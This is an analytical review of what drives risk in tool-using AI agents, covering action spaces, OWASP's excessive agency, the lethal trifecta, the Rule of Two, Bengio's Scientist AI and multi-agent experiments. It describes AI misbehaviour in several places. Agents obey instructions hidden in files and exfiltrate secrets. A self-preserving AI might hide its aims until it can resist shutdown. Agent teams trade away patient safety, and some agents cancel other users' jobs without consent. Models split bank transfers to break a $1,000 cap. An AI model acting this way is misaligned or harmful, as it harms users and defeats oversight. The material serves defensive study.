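Downloads count installations, but Stein can't see whether an agent ever used the tool. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while a company that connects its agent through a menu in Claude's app adds none. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

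The calculation also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for writing, a download counts as 90% action even if the agent only reads. This may make the action share too high in any month, but it would exaggerate the rise only if the proportion of action tools on popular servers had also grown.

The results don't include private tools. A bank is unlikely to publish the tool that its own agents use to move money, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

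People with graduate training in machine learning checked samples of Claude's labels. They agreed with 81% of those for perception, reasoning and action, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.7. They agreed with 72% of those for whether a server was narrow or general-purpose, with a kappa of only 0.3, which Stein calls fair. The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is therefore much less certain than the 38-point rise in action tools. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a trend rather than create one, but nine points is a small change when the checkers disagreed with 28% of the labels.

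Stein's figures are good evidence that agents can do more than they could in 2024, but they can't show whether agents with more tools cause more damage, because Stein doesn't measure harm.

### The same reasoning in computer security

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, applies it by describing an agent as a combination of four things:

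**A = (M, T, E, P)**

M is the model, T its tools, E the environment where they run, and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. Goel attributes the risk to P. The risk arises when the agent has more authority than its task requires and can use that authority through its tools, especially when an outsider can influence what the agent reads.

The description separates tools from privileges, which a count of tools can't do. If the invoice agent runs on a server where the payroll password is stored in a settings file, any program it runs can read that file, even though nobody gave the agent a payroll tool. Goel calls this ambient authority. Two agents with identical tools could have very different powers because of where they run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing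 which actions anyone has authorised.

Goel tested an agent built on GPT-5.1 with five tools, including one for running commands. The agent attempted each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple fix.

| Unsafe behaviour | Fix | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs commands when file tools would do | Allow only the tools needed | 40% | 0% |
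| Obeys instructions hidden in a file | Filter the content | 90% | 50% |
| Reads secrets from its environment | Remove the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Runs a script that sends secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% |

The fixes that restricted what the agent could reach or run worked every time, while filtering what it read left half of the runs unsafe. This fits the action-based view, but the experiment is very small. Zero unsafe runs in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Some of the success was also guaranteed by the design of the fixes, since an agent can't run unnecessary commands without a command tool. Without that tool, its task success also fell from 70% to 60%.

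#### Excessive agency

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a malfunctioning model do damage (*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*). The definition covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it includes those caused by a hidden instruction or an honest error. OWASP identifies the root causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

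OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. Its mail plugin can also send messages, so a malicious email could instruct the assistant to search the inbox and forward sensitive information. The developer could remove the excess functionality by using a plugin that only reads mail. Giving the assistant a read-only login would remove the excess permission, even if the plugin could still send. The user could also reduce the assistant's autonomy by reviewing each message and pressing "send" themselves. Any of these could stop the theft without changing the model.

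OWASP also recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests decide what it may do, instead of leaving that to the model. For example, the invoice agent's $5,000 payment limit should be set at the bank rather than in the agent's written instructions.

Two of the three causes on OWASP's list concern what the agent can do. The third is autonomy, so the account isn't purely action-based. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools where a narrower one would do. An agent that has to save a file should get a tool that saves files, not one that runs any command.

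According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking because security practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. OWASP (2026) also drew on research into thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but the rise in rank reflects practitioners' opinion rather than measured harm.

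#### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some harms require several abilities at once. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and any way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may then fetch the private data and send it out.

Willison's reason is that language models receive everything as one stream of text, so they can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source. Sending data out is also easy. An agent that can load an image from a website can put stolen data in the web address it requests. A single product can combine all three abilities, as GitHub's official MCP server did when it let agents read comments that anyone could post, open private code, and publish changes.

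Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. In doing so, they removed an action instead of waiting for a model that would refuse the instruction. These cases are better evidence for the action-based view than Goel's experiment because they involve real products. Such fixes help less when people combine tools from different makers, since no single company can see the whole combination.

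Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" limits an agent to two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or some other reliable check. The third ability in Simon Willison's similar list, the "lethal trifecta", is only external communication. The Rule of Two also includes changing state, so it covers damage as well as theft.

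The invoice agent has all three properties, because it opens documents from strangers (A), sees the company's accounts (B) and sends payments (C). The company could remove C by having the agent only draft payments. It could remove A by accepting invoices only from suppliers it has already verified. Removing B would make the agent useless, since it can't match an invoice to an order without seeing the order. Meta also allows an agent to change which of these properties it has partway through a session. For example, an agent could search the web and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

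Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An invoice agent restricted to verified suppliers would comply with the rule even if it paid one of them twice. Meta also says a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

The rule also includes a judgement about models' propensity to attempt harmful acts. It treats the chance of an attempt, the first column of the table in the first section, as high whenever an attacker can reach the agent. That is a sensible precaution when nobody can measure the chance well. Meta intends the rule to last only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions.

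### Tools and autonomy in Singapore's frameworks

Two Singapore government documents include an agent's tools in risk assessments. IMDA's framework, introduced in the first section, treats action space and autonomy as separate and illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent.

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists files but needs approval to read one | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
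| **More autonomy** | Reads any file but can't change anything | Browses, writes code and releases it independently |

IMDA's framework lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and its access to sensitive data as factors in impact, and autonomy and task complexity as factors in likelihood. Available actions thus mainly affect how bad an outcome could be, while autonomy and complexity affect how likely it is. The framework doesn't support the claim that any one property matters most.

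In one of its case studies, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, did start from actions. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then chose how much autonomy to allow. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

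Dayos's scores don't include the model's propensity, so the approach works only as well as the company's judgement of each action. A password reset is a doubtful example of a fully reversible action. An impostor who obtains one can copy the employee's files before anyone notices, and changing the password again won't undo that.

IMDA also gives advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with permissive default settings. It recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" one. It also advises companies to enforce human approval through the software where possible, because a model can bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

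The other document, *Capability Risks*, comes from GovTech, the agency that builds technology for Singapore's government. It sorts 45 risks by the capability that creates each one. Cognitive capabilities include reasoning and planning, interaction capabilities involve dealing with people and outside systems, and operational capabilities include running code and managing files.

| Group | Number of risks | Example |
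|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 7 | Planning: the agent ignores the unstated assumptions in an instruction |
| Interaction | 25 | Business transactions: the agent allows an unauthorised payment |
| Operational | 13 | File management: the agent overwrites or deletes a database |

A company can use the list to fill in the rows of the table in the first section. If the invoice agent can make transactions, the company has to consider unauthorised payments and the theft of payment credentials. It can skip the entries on running code if the agent can't do that.

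But GovTech uses "capability" more broadly than Stein uses "action space", because it includes planning and problem-solving, which most accounts treat as properties of the model. The number of entries also doesn't measure severity. Business transactions have two entries and written communication has six, but an unauthorised payment could easily do more harm than all six kinds of bad text.

### Measuring an action space

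Counting tools is a crude way to measure what an agent can do. Two tools may achieve the same result, while one browser can achieve thousands. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. Its definition comes from information theory:

**empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; outcome), over all ways of choosing the actions**

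I is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much the outcome reveals about the agent's actions. In the original definition, the outcome is what the agent later observes. If the actions don't affect the outcome, it reveals nothing about them and empowerment is zero. Unlike the POWER measure in the previous section, empowerment doesn't depend on any goals.

In a deterministic setting, where each sequence of actions always leads to the same result, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose an agent can label an invoice as paid, disputed, held or rejected. It can reach four outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits. With two invoices, it can reach 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes, so its empowerment is 4 bits. A second tool that applies the same four labels would not increase its empowerment, because it leads to no new outcomes.

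Researchers choose how many steps ahead to look, so the measure can also include outcomes that need several tools in sequence. But it counts outcomes without measuring how much damage each one does.

| Agent | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels one invoice | 4 | 2 bits | One wrong label |
| Labels two invoices | 16 | 4 bits | Two wrong labels |
| Labels 50 invoices | 4⁵⁰ | 100 bits | Fifty wrong labels |
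| Either empties the company's account or leaves it alone | 2 | 1 bit | The company loses all its cash |

The most dangerous agent in the table has the lowest empowerment. Empowerment also doesn't change in proportion to the harm that safeguards prevent. If a clerk randomly blocked half of the last agent's attempts to empty the account, the expected loss per attempt would fall by half, but empowerment would fall by about two thirds, from 1 bit to 0.32.

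Relative reachability, a penalty for side effects that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, comes closer to measuring harm. It compares the situation after the agent acts with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is based on how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, averaged across all states, and new options don't cancel out lost ones.

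In a simplified version, suppose ten future states would be reachable if the agent did nothing. Emptying the account makes six of them unreachable, including every state in which the staff get paid on Friday, so the penalty is 6/10. Changing a label that anyone can change back carries no penalty. This ranks the agents in a more sensible order, but without weights every lost state counts equally, so losing six ways to format a report would carry the same penalty as losing six ways to stay solvent.

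Both measures also require a model of what each action leads to. A researcher can build one for the labels an agent puts on invoices, but not for everything an agent could do with a web browser.

### Tools that change autonomy and goals

Stein says that an agent's autonomy and goal complexity don't depend on its tools. This is mostly true of narrow tools. A bank connection lets the invoice agent pay suppliers, but it doesn't improve the agent's planning or remove an approval step.

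A scheduler is different because it makes the agent more autonomous. If the invoice agent works only when a clerk starts it, a tool that sets timers would let it start itself at six every morning.

A code runner can increase both an agent's autonomy and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The agent could write a program that retries failed payments every hour while nobody is watching. It could also save its cash plan for the year in a file and write a simulation to compare the effects of paying different suppliers first. With this help, a model that loses track of a long plan in its context window might manage a much more complex goal.

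Stein's own classification of tools includes tools for breaking down tasks, for memory and for working with other agents. Stein also says that goal complexity depends partly on memory, so an agent that gets its memory from a tool is a counterexample to the claim.

If giving an agent a scheduler counts as configuring it, then configuration includes the choice of tools, and autonomy depends partly on tools. The distinction between autonomy and available actions still helps a developer who is deciding whether to remove an approval step or a bank connection. It is less reliable when a company adds a general-purpose tool, because autonomy, goal complexity and available actions may all increase together.

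### What a list of tools leaves out

The most obvious omission is propensity, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile also leaves out. Whether the tools themselves alter an agent's propensity is a separate question that needs experiments.

The data also lack context about how each tool is used. A tool that edits files could correct a spelling mistake in a letter or change an account number in the supplier register. Stein acknowledges this gap and suggests monitoring whole agents and their actions in outside systems, as well as their tools.

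An agent can also do harm through text alone. Of GovTech's 45 risks, 12 come from producing text, images or other media, and they include giving unqualified financial advice and making up facts. An invoice agent with no tools for acting could wrongly tell the finance director that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, and the director might cancel a valuable contract. The director has far more authority than the company would give the agent through any tool, and probably faces fewer controls. An action-based analysis can include this harm only if it counts persuading people as an action, but then almost every agent has a large action space.

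General-purpose tools are the biggest problem for this view because their risks depend on how agents use them. As Stein points out, a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks, but a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. Stein's method counts browsers but can't classify what agents do with them, and general-purpose tools now account for half of tool downloads. The method would also stop working if agents began writing their own tools as needed.

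Stein suggests tracking "skills", published workflows that tell an agent how to combine tools for a particular job. Developers or regulators could require a person to confirm their identity for consequential actions such as large transfers, whichever tool the agent uses. Permissions could also depend on what the agent is doing with a tool at the time. A company whose invoice agent has a browser would learn more from a list of the agent's passwords than from a list of its tools.

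## The view that risk comes from combinations

Giving the invoice agent a web browser can increase its autonomy, the complexity of its goals and the number of actions available to it at once. Some researchers therefore think that danger requires a combination of properties in one agent, or that harm can arise from interactions between agents that would each behave well alone.

### Three pillars of agency

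The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made a prominent argument of this kind. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are mainly concerned with loss of control, in which a highly capable AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop it. They claim that a system needs three "pillars of agency" to pose this danger:

- Affordances: the actions open to the system, or its action space.
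- Goal-directedness: a drive to bring about some outcomes rather than others.
- Intelligence: the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Each pillar is a matter of degree, but removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be brilliant and want many things, yet can't act on the world. A program that retries failed payments has a bank login and a goal of sorts, but it can't work out how to stop someone from switching it off. A brilliant system with a bank login but no goals would have no reason to send money anywhere.

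Bengio and colleagues don't count autonomy as one of the pillars. They expect a self-preserving system to hide its aims until it could resist a shutdown, so supervision would appear to work until it failed. They would rather change the system itself than rely on supervision.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a different set of three conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from having power over people.

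| Bengio and colleagues | Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Advanced capability and strategic awareness |
| Goal-directedness | Agentic planning |
| Affordances | Not listed separately |

Carlsmith does not include a separate condition for tools or permissions. Leaving it out makes some sense for a system that is better than any human at persuasion, since it could talk someone into giving it a login. The omission matters more for weaker systems, which are less able to get access this way.

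Both lists describe the conditions for a catastrophe, but ordinary harm requires much less. The invoice agent falls far short of Carlsmith's first condition and may have no goals beyond its instructions, but it can still misread an account number and send $200,000 to a stranger. The claim that all three pillars are necessary therefore has little relevance to most of the losses a finance department would worry about.

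### Removing the goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence, eliminates the goals and restricts the actions. Limiting intelligence is an option for narrow tasks, but it would give up much of what makes advanced AI useful. Actions are hard to restrict completely, because even a system confined to a sealed computer can influence the people who read its output. In theory, removing one of the three should be enough, but they work on two because agency comes in degrees and safety measures can fail.

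A Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. For example, the system might report a 3% chance that an invoice is genuine, but it would have no preference about whether the company paid it.

Training is supposed to prevent such preferences from forming. Unlike a system trained by reinforcement learning, the Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers would not feed back into its training. Each well-posed question would have only one correct probability, so the system could not choose among correct answers based on their effects. It would also keep no memory between questions in which to carry a plan forward.

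It would also have to separate facts from what people say about them. A supplier's email saying that a bill is overdue would count as evidence that the supplier said so, while the claim that the bill is overdue would have its own probability. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and Bengio and colleagues worry that they also learn human aims from it, including self-preservation.

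Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the safety argument in mathematical form. They count a predictor as dangerous if it would make some specified harm too likely even with a safety check on its answers. Under their assumptions:

**chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

They group possible predictors by training score and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented figures, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. The bound is only as good as their arguments that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never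 rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

The proof covers only misalignment, one of the four areas of harm from the first section. It doesn't address misuse or honest mistakes, and it applies to one predictor at a time. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor, which has been the critics' main focus.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection is that anyone could restore the missing pillar. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to bring the number of overdue bills to zero, carry out that action through a bank connection, add the result to the next query and repeat. The predictor would have no goal, but the program and the predictor together would behave as if they had one. Existing agents already work in a similar way.

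In *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one participant argues that a system that only grades chess moves becomes a player, without any change to the system, as soon as someone plays the move it grades highest. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on the same forum, adds that a truthful answer to a question about curing cancer might include instructions for building an agent. Its author also suspects that enough intelligence would bring the other two pillars with it, in which case nobody could remove one and keep the rest.

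Bengio and colleagues raise the problem themselves. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an answer or action leads to harm and block it if that probability exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, suggest that a public version could accept only factual questions and refuse to say what an agent would do in the user's position. They also make a weaker claim about the pillars, that removing one "substantially reduces" the risk.

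A defender in the LessWrong discussion argues instead that training on outcomes produces a system whose outputs tend to cause a certain result even when people try to prevent it. A predictor's answer, in this view, doesn't depend on what people plan to do with it, so they can change their plans without the predictor counteracting the change. The defender accepts that a feedback loop with the outside world could easily produce dangerous agency.

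By April 2026, Bengio was planning to build such an agent deliberately. He told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that an honest predictor could estimate whether an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that an agent could use those estimates to choose its actions. Bengio believes the same mathematics can provide similar guarantees for this agent, but concedes that someone could remove the guardrail.

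The proposal would still leave a goal in the system, but the goal would be in a program that people can read instead of somewhere in a trained network. That would help a company that wants to know whether its invoice agent's goal is to pay suppliers or to shorten a list. It wouldn't protect against someone writing a harmful goal into the program, so controlling who may add tools and a loop would matter as much as how the predictor was trained.

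### Why there may be no main driver

If loss of control needs all three pillars, none of them is more necessary than the others. But people who ask for the main driver of risk usually want to know which factor accounts for most of the difference between a safer agent and a more dangerous one. The formula from the first section shows why that question may have no general answer.

Suppose a company upgrades its invoice agent, and all three factors for one harmful action get worse. The figures are invented, and damage is in thousands of dollars.

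| Factor | Before | After | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 15% |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 35% |
| Damage | 10 | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| **Expected harm** | **0.01** | **1** | **100** | **100%** |

Expected harm rises a hundredfold, from $10 to $1,000. The shares in the last column use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, and the logarithms of the three factors, 2, 5 and 10, are about 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Damage rises tenfold, so it accounts for half of the increase.

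That answer depends on the starting point. If the old model had attempted the act only once in 1,000 opportunities, the chance of an attempt would have risen twentyfold instead of doubling. The model would then be the largest factor, with a share of 43%, compared with 33% for damage and 23% for weaker checks. The upgraded agent is equally dangerous in both cases.

A finance director might prefer to measure the expected loss in dollars rather than logarithms. It rises by $990, and the amount due to each factor depends on which one the company changes first.

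| Order of changes | Due to attempts | Due to weaker checks | Due to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, checks, damage | $10 | $80 | $900 |
| Damage, checks, attempts | $500 | $400 | $90 |

Doubling the chance of a harmful attempt adds $10 to the expected loss when little is at stake and people stop most attempts, but $500 when the agent has a large account and weak supervision. Averaging over the six orders in which the three factors could change attributes about 20% of the total increase to the model, 36% to the checks and 44% to the damage. These shares depend on a convention for dividing credit and don't measure a property of the agent.

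Logarithms avoid the problem of order only if each change affects one factor, and new tools may affect both the damage and the chance of an attempt. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that putting a model into a system with scientific tools can make it comply with more harmful chemistry requests. Suppose the chance of an attempt doubles only when the invoice agent has both a harder goal and new tools, because the goal gives it a reason to get around a control and the tools give it a way. If the company adds the tools first, the 15% share for attempts goes to the goal. If it sets the goal first, that share goes to the tools, on top of their 50% for damage, and the goal gets nothing.

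Which factor explains most of the differences in risk depends on which agents are being compared. A firm that runs one model in 40 products will probably find that most of the differences come from tools and approval rules. A laboratory that tests 40 models with the same tools in the same setting will find that the differences come from the models. Researchers who disagree about the main source of risk may just be thinking of different sets of agents.

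### A team with nobody in charge

Everything so far concerns one agent at a time, but a list of each agent's properties or tools can miss harm that depends on how agents work together. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders couldn't message each other, but all could edit files and run programs in a shared workspace.

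One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

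Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

In a second job, recommending news articles, agents had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

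Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help. A coder responsible for one part may never run the whole program and see that it sends sick patients home, or may see this and treat it as someone else's problem. Based on another model's reading of the transcripts, teams tested the complete program less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but on the news job they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

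Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis job. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. It brought teams close to the single agent's level in almost every case, though an 8-point gap remained with Opus 4.6 on the news job.

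The safety lead is the most informative part of the study for the wider dispute. It had the same model and tools as the other coders, who could already edit files in the shared workspace, and differed only in its instructions. An inspector who scored each coder's autonomy and listed its tools could easily have missed what made one team safer than another.

The experiment used only Claude models, and the basic team was poorly designed for noticing problems because the coders couldn't talk to each other. The two goals were also deliberately incompatible, so the results measure which goal a team sacrificed. A hospital with enough money for both might see a much smaller gap. But the effect of the safety lead is stronger evidence than the 84% figure, because Srinivasan and colleagues changed the team and observed the result instead of inferring a cause from transcripts.

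### One agent per person

Agents may also share a resource without sharing a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could communicate.

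| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Group orders and bookings | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice the team's rate | |

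The teams failed for different reasons. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, many never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents were instead too forceful, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good result for the group can hide bad treatment of individual users.

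At the clinic, the problem was often that agents didn't act on information they had. In the scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some urgent patients, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. In group bookings, timing mattered more. Users' agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was often not in that agent's context by the time it paid.

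Different failures needed different remedies. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better at every size, and a lead with instructions to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. For group bookings, giving a lead sole control of checkout barely helped. Teams that had failed before succeeded 47% of the time with a lead and 46% when they tried again without one. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. At the clinic, stricter instructions raised success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

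Many of these failures are only poor service, but nine of the booking scenarios involved safety, such as one in which the user had to eat early because of medication. Paliskara and colleagues also cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as evidence that groups of agents can already do serious harm.

Replacing every team with a coordinator would create a different risk. A coordinator needs access to every user's requests, so an attacker who hijacked it could harm all the users at once. Using several agents with narrow roles, as IMDA advises, reduces that risk but makes coordination harder. Often nobody can choose between the two designs, because the agents belong to different people who use the same calendar.

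### When many agents make the same mistake

Agents can fail together without communicating. If 1,000 companies use invoice agents built on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past one agent may get past nearly all of them. Engineers call this correlated failure, and it can harm many companies at once even if each agent is as reliable as before.

Suppose each of N agents has a probability p of being fooled, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for identical ones. On average, Np agents will pay the forgery, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is:

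**variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]**

The standard deviation, its square root, gives a typical distance from the average. For 1,000 agents with a 1% chance each:

| Correlation | Average number fooled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A forger can expect to fool about ten companies if there is no correlation, and will almost never fool 30. If the correlation is perfect, the forger has a 99% chance of fooling no companies and a 1% chance of fooling all of them. Compared with no correlation, even a correlation of 0.01 triples the spread in the number of companies fooled.

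If each company's loss is separate, total expected harm is the same in every row. It rises when losses do more damage together than separately, as in Stein's example of a bank run, where a bank could survive ten withdrawals but not 1,000. Attackers add to the risk because they don't have to wait for a failure to happen by chance. A forger could buy the same invoice agent, try forgeries on it until one worked, and then send that one to the other 999 companies.

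An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how much correlation alone can matter. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and had up to eight jobs to complete. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number in their instructions, while in another they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of instructions, distributed differently among the groups.

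With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the numbers were the same and 7.25 when they were different. The agents chose option A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. The choices were distributed differently within each group, which an average over individual agents would not show. Using different numbers is an easy remedy, but it doesn't work for every model, since another model, Haiku, chose A in every condition.

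Automated checks are also weaker when the checker and the agent use the same model. Suppose the invoice agent accepts 1% of forgeries and a second model, used as a checker, misses 10% of those. One forgery in 1,000 gets through if their errors are unrelated. But if the checker is a copy of the agent's model and misses every forgery the agent accepted, one in 100 gets through, the same as with no checker. A guardrail that is another copy of the Scientist AI could have the same weakness if both copies misjudge the same danger. A company can reduce shared errors by using a checker from a different developer, or by having the checker compare the account number with the supplier register instead of reading the invoice again.

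## Whether tools change what an agent tries to do

The table in the first section lists how likely a model is to attempt each harmful act. Adding a tool adds rows to the table, but it may also change the likelihoods already listed. Stein's argument that the tendency comes from the model and the tools turn it into harm is consistent with those likelihoods staying the same. If they do, a company can measure a model's propensity once, perhaps by questioning it in a chat window, and reuse the result in every product. If having tools makes a model more willing to break rules, propensity and action space can't be assessed separately, and the company has to test again whenever it adds a tool.

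Suppose the company had filled in that column from a chat test, but the model attempts each act 50% more often when it has tools. The company would estimate a monthly total of $1,600, when the true total would be $2,400.

### A bank with a $1,000 limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) make the most direct claim that tools change what an agent chooses to do, in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the cap.

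Every request ran in three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply. In the second, it could make transfers, and the simulation let violations go through. In the third, it could make transfers, but the simulation blocked violations. There were 50 requests of each of five types, and 1,500 runs in total. The types were baseline requests, transfers described as internal adjustments, transfers that needed some arithmetic first, claims of administrative authority, and emergencies.

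| Type of request | Llama, violations with tools | Mistral, violations with tools | Mistral, unsafe advice without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | None reported |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama gave no unsafe advice without tools. The paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in the text-only setting, but the last column contradicts that for Mistral. Mistral's figure for emergencies was the same with and without tools.

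Yu and colleagues' experimental design can't support their conclusion that tools are a primary driver of misalignment. A model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so its violation rate had to be zero, regardless of what it would have done with the tool. Comparing unsafe advice with unsafe transfers is fairer, but those are different acts. Declining is also the easy reply for a model that can't send the money.

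Pressure doesn't explain the results well either, since Llama broke the rules five times as often on baseline requests as in emergencies. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment used only one kind of task. But the experiment does show that a model can refuse to make a payment in chat and then make it when it has the tools to do so, which is reason enough not to rely on the chat test.

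### Attempted and completed violations

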